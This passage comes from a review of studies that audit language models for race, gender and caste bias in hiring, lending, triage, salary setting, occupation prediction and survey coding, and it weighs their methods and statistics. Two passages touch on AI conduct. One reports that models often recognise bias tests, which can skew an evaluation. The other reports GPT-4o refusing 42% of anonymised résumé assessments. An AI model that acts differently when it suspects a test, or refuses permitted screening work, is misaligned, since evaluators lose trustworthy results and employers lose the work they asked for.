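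There were nine cases, one for each combination of a model and a task. In eight of them, at least two cues gave racial differences in opposite directions, with 95% intervals that didn't overlap. The same was true of gender. An auditor who used a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the racial difference 32.4% of the time, and about the gender difference 22.6% of the time. Many of the differences were small, which makes their direction easier to reverse.

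A test based on names wouldn't detect the effect of a user's dialect. OLMo2-7B never identified the writer of a dialect prompt as Black, yet its answers differed more between dialect and standard English than the other two models' answers did. It may have responded to the grammar without inferring the writer's race. Black users who write in this dialect would still get different answers.

### Rating, deciding and ranking

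In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the form of the decision matters in much newer models. FairFund-Bench, an earlier study of charitable aid, reported that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

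The study used 12 applications for each field and tested each with 40 different names. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, or ranked four at a time. Three fields, three kinds of decision and four comparisons (Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants each with White applicants, and women with men) gave 36 planned contrasts.

None of the 36 results remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The correction is needed because 36 tests at the usual 5% level would produce about two false positives even if no real differences existed. Some of the results are still suggestive. In lending, applications with Black names got ratings 0.045 points higher than those with White names, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.074. The p-value of about 0.002 would be significant in a single test, but with 36 tests the threshold is about 0.0014.

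To check that the method could detect a difference, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial ones in the triage rankings. They measured a planted difference of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. They measured differences of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but with margins of error that included zero. The ranking penalty in the aid study was 0.067 positions, so this check doesn't show that the method could have detected it.

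The stronger evidence comes from setting a limit in advance and asking whether the data exclude anything larger. The limits were the sizes reported in the aid study:

| Black minus White names | Difference (95% interval) | Limit set in advance | Differences excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, rating | +0.047 points (0.002 to 0.092) | 0.090 | above 0.084 |
| Hiring, ranking | +0.008 positions (−0.044 to 0.060) | 0.067 | above 0.052 |

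In the hiring rankings, an average penalty for Black names of more than 0.052 positions is unlikely. A penalty of that size would move about one applicant in 19 down by one place. The researchers reached this precision by adding 12,000 ranked applications after seeing their first estimate, and they disclosed that they had done so. In lending and triage, the estimates from the rankings were too imprecise to exclude a penalty of the published size. The penalty in the aid study also applied to Asian applicants, but the extra data make the estimate more precise only for Black applicants.

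Averaging the results of five models could also cancel out differences in opposite directions, though the estimates for the individual models varied little. The test used only names, and the researchers didn't check whether the models associated them with the intended race. It also allowed ties, so a forced ranking like the one in the aid study might still reveal a preference. Finally, the models judged complete applications, where a name is likely to have less influence than in an ambiguous biography.

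When the four applications were identical apart from the names, or differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, the models gave all four the same rank every time. These ties can't show that a model is fair, because it may just give equal ranks to equal texts. The ranking results therefore come from sets in which the applications differed in quality, with the names balanced across the quality levels.

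Models often recognise such tests. When asked to explain in their own words what a set of identical applications was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. For sets of mixed quality, they chose "fairness test" from a list 70% of the time but gave that description in their own words only 2% of the time. They also chose it from the list for 74% of the mixed-quality sets in which all four names signalled the same race and gender.

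The order of the applications had a small effect, with being listed first improving an applicant's rank by 0.11 positions (interval 0.03 to 0.18). In standardised units this is about twice the largest demographic difference in the rankings, but the data are not enough to establish that it is larger. The effect is far smaller than the order effects Bhetwal and colleagues found when models chose between two names on almost no evidence.

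Rewording the instructions made no detectable difference here. In a first analysis, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower than White ones under one new wording. The researchers then noticed that their schedule had given the Black names weaker applications, which had an average rating of 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for the applications with White names. When they compared ratings of the same applications, the effect of the wording shrank to 0.01 points.

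This stability contrasts with the large effects of wording on Winogender and RoBERTa. The newer models may be more consistent, or a full application may leave less for the wording to influence. The studies differ in both respects, so their results don't show which explanation is right. A direct test would give the same current model short ambiguous sentences, real biographies and full applications, each with the same set of paraphrased instructions.

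For occupation prediction, such a test could put every name into every biography with, say, ten different instructions, shuffling the list of permitted occupations each time. It could repeat this with pronouns or a stated gender in place of names. If the model correctly identified dietitians more often when they had women's names under all ten instructions, that would be convincing evidence that gendered names affect its predictions. If the difference ranged from −3 to +8 points across the instructions, the range would matter more than the average, and a report should give both.

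## Do these tests predict what happens in hiring and other real uses?

Suppose a model identifies dietitians more often when they have women's names, however the researcher words the question. A clinic hiring a dietitian already knows the occupation and wants to know whom to interview, so it would not ask the model to identify the occupation.

Occupation prediction has a correct answer, and a name can be evidence about it, because more nurses are called Bonnie than Hunter. In hiring, when two applicants for the same job have the same qualifications, their names give no legitimate reason to prefer one. Applicants also compete, so a preference too slight to change a predicted occupation can still decide who gets an interview. Developers also train chatbots to avoid discrimination, and this training may have more effect on prompts that look like hiring than on questions about someone's occupation.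 A model could therefore misclassify half of all female surgeons as physicians and still rate a male and a female applicant equally when it is told that both are surgeons.

### From associations to gaps on biographies

A simpler link to check is whether a model's associations between jobs and pronouns predict its TPR gaps. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested this with RoBERTa. Before training it on occupations, they measured how strongly it linked each of the 28 jobs in Bias in Bios with "she" rather than "he":

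$$\mathrm{PRB}_y = \log\frac{p_{y,\text{she}}}{\pi_{y,\text{she}}} - \log\frac{p_{y,\text{he}}}{\pi_{y,\text{he}}}$$

Here $p_{y,\text{she}}$ is the probability the model gives to a sentence such as "she is a nurse", and $\pi_{y,\text{she}}$ is the probability when the job is hidden. Dividing by $\pi$ removes any general preference for one pronoun. They then trained RoBERTa on scrubbed biographies and divided the women's TPR by the men's in each occupation.

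The association score and the TPR ratios had a correlation of 0.43 across occupations, so the score accounts for about 18% of the variation in the ratios. The associations may not cause even that much of the variation. When Steed and colleagues erased RoBERTa's associations by replacing its pre-trained weights with random ones, training on the biographies produced nearly the same pattern of gaps (a correlation of 0.93 with the original). When they weakened the associations with a debiasing method, the trained classifier still correctly identified male surgeons at 1.3 times the rate for female surgeons.

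The share of women in each occupation's training biographies predicted the ratios much better. A 10% increase in that share went with a 6.5% increase in the TPR ratio. But when the researchers balanced the numbers of women and men in each occupation, the gaps hardly changed. The share of women therefore seems to be a marker for something else in the biographies, probably their wording.

Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated much of this with BERT and got mostly the same results, including the failure of balancing. Their main addition was a more thorough kind of scrubbing, in which they deleted the 75 words whose BERT vectors were closest to those of "he" and "she", and the gap shrank in every occupation. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports that reducing bias before task training can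 help if researchers train the model on other tasks with a bias-reducing objective. Steed and colleagues see no conflict, since in both cases later training partly overwrites what the model learned earlier.

These results apply to classifiers trained on thousands of labelled biographies. A chatbot answering zero-shot has had no such training to override its earlier associations, so the link could be stronger there.

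### From associations to decisions

Steed and colleagues asked whether an association score predicts *which occupations* have large gaps in one model, but a company choosing a model needs to know whether the score predicts *which models* will treat applicants unequally. Abdullah X tested this in the study of Chilean surnames described earlier, where elite surnames had clear associations with status but almost no effect on decisions. For four of the eight models, the table shows how much more probable a prestigious school or university is for an elite surname than for a common one, and how much ratings differ between otherwise identical applicants with the two kinds of surname.

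| | Association (points) | Decision (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +62.1 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +53.6 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | +40.8 | −0.05 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +7.0 | +0.10 |

Across all eight models, the correlation between association and effect on decisions was 0.20. Gemini has the strongest association but no measurable effect on decisions. Llama has one of the weakest associations, yet its very small effect on decisions is the only one that would pass an ordinary significance test.

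With eight models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The models also treated people almost equally, so there was little unequal treatment to predict. The study therefore can't show whether associations predict unequal treatment among models that do treat people unequally.

The association score depends on how the question is asked. Abdullah X made the models divide 100 points among levels of status, then repeated the question but allowed them to decline. GPT-5.4 Mini had given elite surnames a large advantage the first time, but when allowed to decline, it and three other models did so every time.

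### Hiring and paying the people in the biographies

*You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* comes closest to connecting Bias in Bios with hiring, because it puts its 320 names into texts from that dataset. It tests GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B on choosing whom to hire and setting a salary.

The hiring task gave the model an occupation and eight first names, one from each of the study's eight groups, but no biographies. The prompt said the candidates had similar education and experience and asked for one name. The researchers repeated this 400 times for each of 40 occupations, with different names in shuffled order. If a model had no preference, each group would be chosen most often in about five occupations. White women's names were chosen most often in 28 with GPT-3.5 and in 26 with Llama 3. Among 30 occupations with matching labour statistics, half of which employ mostly women, GPT-3.5 chose mostly women's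 names in 23 and Llama 3 in 22. GPT-3.5 favoured Black names for only a few jobs, including rapper.

A forced choice can turn a slight preference into the same answer every time, and the White names may also have benefited from being more common in the training text.

For the salary task, the researchers took 20 biographies from each of the 28 occupations, split evenly between women and men. GPT-4o replaced the names with a placeholder and "he" and "she" with "they", and the researchers checked the results by hand. They then put every name into every biography and asked the models for an annual salary. In nearly all occupations with a statistically significant difference, the models offered less to women's names; the exceptions were DJ, model and rapper. The average size of these gaps was 0.73% for GPT-3.5 and 1.17% for Llama 3. The Llama 3 gap is about $1,200 on a salary of $100,000.

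GPT-3.5 favored different groups when choosing candidates than when setting pay. It chose candidates with White women's names most often, but offered them less than those with White men's names in 19 of 28 occupations and never offered them significantly more. It rarely chose candidates with Black men's names, but offered them more than those with White men's names in 16 occupations and less in one. Some pay gaps were much larger without biographies. Llama 3's offers to surgeons were lowest for those with Black women's names, at 10% below average, and highest for those with White men's names, at 13% above average.

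The study doesn't test whether TPR gaps predict salary gaps, because it didn't have the models predict occupations. A researcher could run that test on the same 560 texts by having Llama 3 predict the occupation under every name, computing how much women's names raise or lower the TPR for each occupation, and comparing this with the salary gap in the same occupation. But with only 28 occupations, the correlation would have a margin of error of almost 0.4 either way, so the test could detect only a fairly strong link.

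### A gap that changed direction

Later studies give models whole applications. The largest, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), used about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs at large US companies. Each advertisement had four pairs of applicants. The two applicants in a pair had the same education and work history, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. Fourteen models judged each applicant separately, answering "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a telephone interview, which gave 24,024 pairs per model. A second set of 48,048 pairs compared men's and women's names in 13 of the models.

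GPT-3.5, from 2023, answered "yes" 2.12 percentage points more often for White names than for Black names, and 1.92 points more often for men's names than for women's. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. Two of the nine results were not significant after correction for testing many models. On gender, ten of the 12 later models favoured women's names, by up to 5.80 points, and two showed no clear difference. The results are broadly consistent with the null result of Vohra and Ravikiran, who tested five even newer models.

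Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models and suggest that changes in later training caused it. The evidence for a reversal is weak because only one of the models is from 2023, and the study didn't test the proposed cause. Most of the 14 models are small or cheap versions, so the results may not hold for the strongest current models. The names, such as Lakisha and Jamal, come from well-known discrimination studies, so a model trained on text about those studies may recognise the test.

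For gender, there is a further reason to doubt that 2023 models generally favoured men. GPT-3.5 did so in this audit, but not when it had to choose among names:

| What GPT-3.5 had to do | Gender it favoured | Race it favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one of eight names (*You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*) | Women, in 23 of 30 occupations | White, in 38 of 40 occupations |
| Set a salary from a biography (*You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*) | Men, in most occupations with a clear gap | Black men over White men, in 16 of 28 occupations |
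| Accept or reject one applicant (Gao and colleagues) | Men, by 1.92 points | White, by 2.12 points |

The two studies may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, and they tested different names and jobs. Still, the results in the table make it hard to say that the model's gender bias has a single direction.

Other models of the same age gave similar results. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) report experiments from a 2024 thesis on seven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral and three sizes of Llama 2. They combined 120 real résumés with men's and women's names, or with neutral names followed by pronouns. In separate prompts, they asked the models how qualified the applicant was, whether to hire them and what to pay them. Across all models, women were 14% more likely to get the job than men with the same résumé, and mostly got higher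 ratings. But all the models except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less money on average. The largest gap was in Mistral's offers for consulting jobs, where women were offered 89 cents for every dollar offered to men. Across all industries, the gap was under three cents.

These models favour women in hiring decisions but usually favour men on pay, so an auditor who checked only one could draw the wrong conclusion about the other. Gerszberg and colleagues suggest that a model may overcompensate when it detects a risk of giving a biased answer. That might explain the hiring result, but not why models don't overcompensate in the same way on pay.

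They also tried asking for reasons and adding a statement about diversity and fairness, and concluded that neither reliably reduced bias. This part is weaker because they scored bias as one minus the p-value of a statistical test and expected an unbiased model to score near zero. When two groups don't differ, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so an unbiased model would score about 0.5 on average. With enough prompts, even a trivial difference would score almost 1.

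*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the preference for women appears outside English. The researchers took 60 anonymous résumés from finance and healthcare, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite them in the standard Japanese format, and prompted five models entirely in Japanese. Each résumé appeared with 12 men's and 12 women's first names and the surname Sato. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. The difference was clear in four of the models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, but not in Llama 3.3 70B.

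Telling the models to ignore names and gender made no meaningful difference. Replacing the name with a placeholder removed almost all of the effect, but GPT-4o then refused 42% of the prompts. An employer who hides names to make screening fairer may therefore use software that refuses to assess many applicants.

### Why a reversed gap can look fair

Many tests are designed on the assumption that bias runs against women or Black people. If a benchmark subtracted the Black callback rate from the White one and treated lower scores as fairer, the results of Gao and colleagues would make Llama 3.1 8B the fairest of the 14 models, at −3.01 points, even though its callback rate was higher for Black applicants. GPT-5.4-mini, at −0.14, would rank well below it despite treating the two groups far more equally. A method that "reduced bias" by raising Black applicants' scores would make Llama's results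 even less equal. A benchmark should measure how far the gap is from zero in either direction and report its sign.

The correlation that De-Arteaga and colleagues used for Bias in Bios has a different limitation. It measures whether a model follows occupational stereotypes, but it can't detect a general preference for women or men. Suppose a model's gaps (women minus men) are −20 points for surgeons, 0 for physicians and +20 for nurses. If the result for women rises by 10 points in every job, the gaps become −10, +10 and +30, but their correlation with the share of women in each job stays exactly the same.

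The preference for women in the Japanese study looks general. It appeared for doctors and finance managers as well as for nurses and secretaries, and it was smallest for nurses, whereas a stereotype would have favoured women as nurses and men as doctors. A model could easily fail to recognise female surgeons from their biographies and also rate women slightly higher when they apply for surgical posts.

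### What an average near zero can hide

An overall gap is an average over jobs, so gaps in opposite directions cancel. In this invented example, a model judges 500 matched pairs of applicants for each of two jobs:

| | Women called back | Men called back | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 300 (60%) | 250 (50%) | +10 points |
| Engineer | 200 (40%) | 250 (50%) | −10 points |
| Both jobs | 500 (50%) | 500 (50%) | 0 |

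The bottom row alone makes the model look fair, but the model is steering women towards nursing and away from engineering. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) looks for this pattern in models' recommendations for real job advertisements. It matches each advertisement to a standard US occupation and computes the index of dissimilarity. In its usual form, this index uses the same formula that Kher and colleagues applied to predicted occupations, but with callbacks instead of predictions. In the example, nursing accounts for 60% of the women's callbacks and 50% of the men's, so the index is 0.1. This means that one in ten of the women's callbacks would have to move from nursing to engineering to match the men's distribution.

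A gap of zero is a more sensible target here than it was for the biographies, because the matched women and men have the same qualifications and apply for the same posts.

Differences can also cancel within one job. GPT-5.4-mini's racial gap of 0.14 points is a net difference of about 34 pairs out of 24,024. Yet changing the name reversed the decision in at least 547 pairs for every model released since 2024, and in 3,643 (15%) for Llama 3.1 8B. Some of these reversals may be due to particular names rather than to race. Comparing pairs of applicants who both have White names would be a useful control. If those decisions differed just as often, the models would be unstable rather than racially biased, though applicants could still lose interviews because of their names.

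Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found something similar in India. They compared surnames associated with officially protected castes and tribes with other surnames on résumés for 14 jobs, and found no significant overall effect in four models. But individual scores sometimes differed greatly. For one version of an orthopaedic surgeon's résumé, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave Rahul Damor, whose surname is in the protected group, 30 points out of 100 and Rahul Tiwari 70. For a legal job, Nemotron-3-Ultra gave Sneha Yadav, whose surname is in the protected group, 78 and Sneha Jha 55. The researchers picked these extreme cases from a large set after seeing the results. Repeated runs with the same names would show how much of each difference was chance.

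In the same study, Roy and colleagues deleted three required qualifications from each résumé. Nemotron's score out of 100 fell for all 14 jobs, but its shortlisting rate fell for only two. If missing qualifications barely change a yes-or-no decision, a name is unlikely to change it either, so equal callback rates in a yes-or-no audit are weak evidence that the model doesn't prefer one group. Such a preference could still matter when an employer ranks applicants by score.

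None of these experiments followed a real applicant through a company's hiring process. In June 2026, as Gao and colleagues note, a US federal judge ruled that Workday, which sells recruitment software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. An audit of a general chatbot can't settle such a case, because the recruitment software may use a different model, different instructions and additional rules.

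### Coding survey answers

Statistical offices and survey researchers ask people what they do for work and need software to match each answer to a code in an official list of occupations. In *Mind the Gap*, Kononykhina, Haensch and Kreuter (2025) tested whether language models do this equally well for women and men in German, where most job titles have a masculine and a feminine form. For example, "Autor" is a male author and "Autorin" a female one.

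They tested five embedding models, which turn a text into a vector, on 39 such pairs from a German telephone survey. For each title, the software listed the five official occupations, out of 1,286, whose vectors were most similar to the title's. They tried seven versions of the official texts, using descriptions, typical tasks, example titles or combinations of these. Depending on the model and the version, the two titles got different lists in 54% to 82% of the pairs.

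These percentages sound worse than they are, because a pair counts as different if even one of the five suggestions differs. If the fifth and sixth most similar occupations are nearly tied, a tiny change in the vector can swap them. Some differences were larger. "Autor" and "Autorin" had the same first suggestion, but three of the five differed, with composer and publishing manager on the man's list and editor and notary on the woman's. We can't tell how much of the effect is due to gender and how much to any change of spelling without knowing how often two ordinary synonyms, such as "Autor" and "Schriftsteller" (writer), get different lists.

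It matters more whether the correct code appears on the list. The share of titles for which it does is a kind of TPR, so the difference between feminine and masculine titles can be compared with the gaps on Bias in Bios. OpenAI's model did best. For about 62% of titles, its list included the code that professional coders had chosen. In one version, it included the code for 28 of the 39 feminine titles (72%) and 21 of the 39 masculine ones (54%). This is only weak evidence that the model favours women, because the samples are small and the gap is the largest of 35 such comparisons. IBM's model had a 15-point gap in favour of masculine titles in one version and was otherwise fairly balanced.

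If software miscodes female authors as editors more often than it does male authors, official figures on the number and pay of women in both occupations will be wrong, even though nobody loses a job through a wrong survey code. Removing names and pronouns wouldn't help, because the job title itself shows the person's gender. The software could instead look up the male and female forms of every title and merge the two lists of suggested codes. Women and men with the same job would then always get the same suggestions, though the correct code could still be missing.
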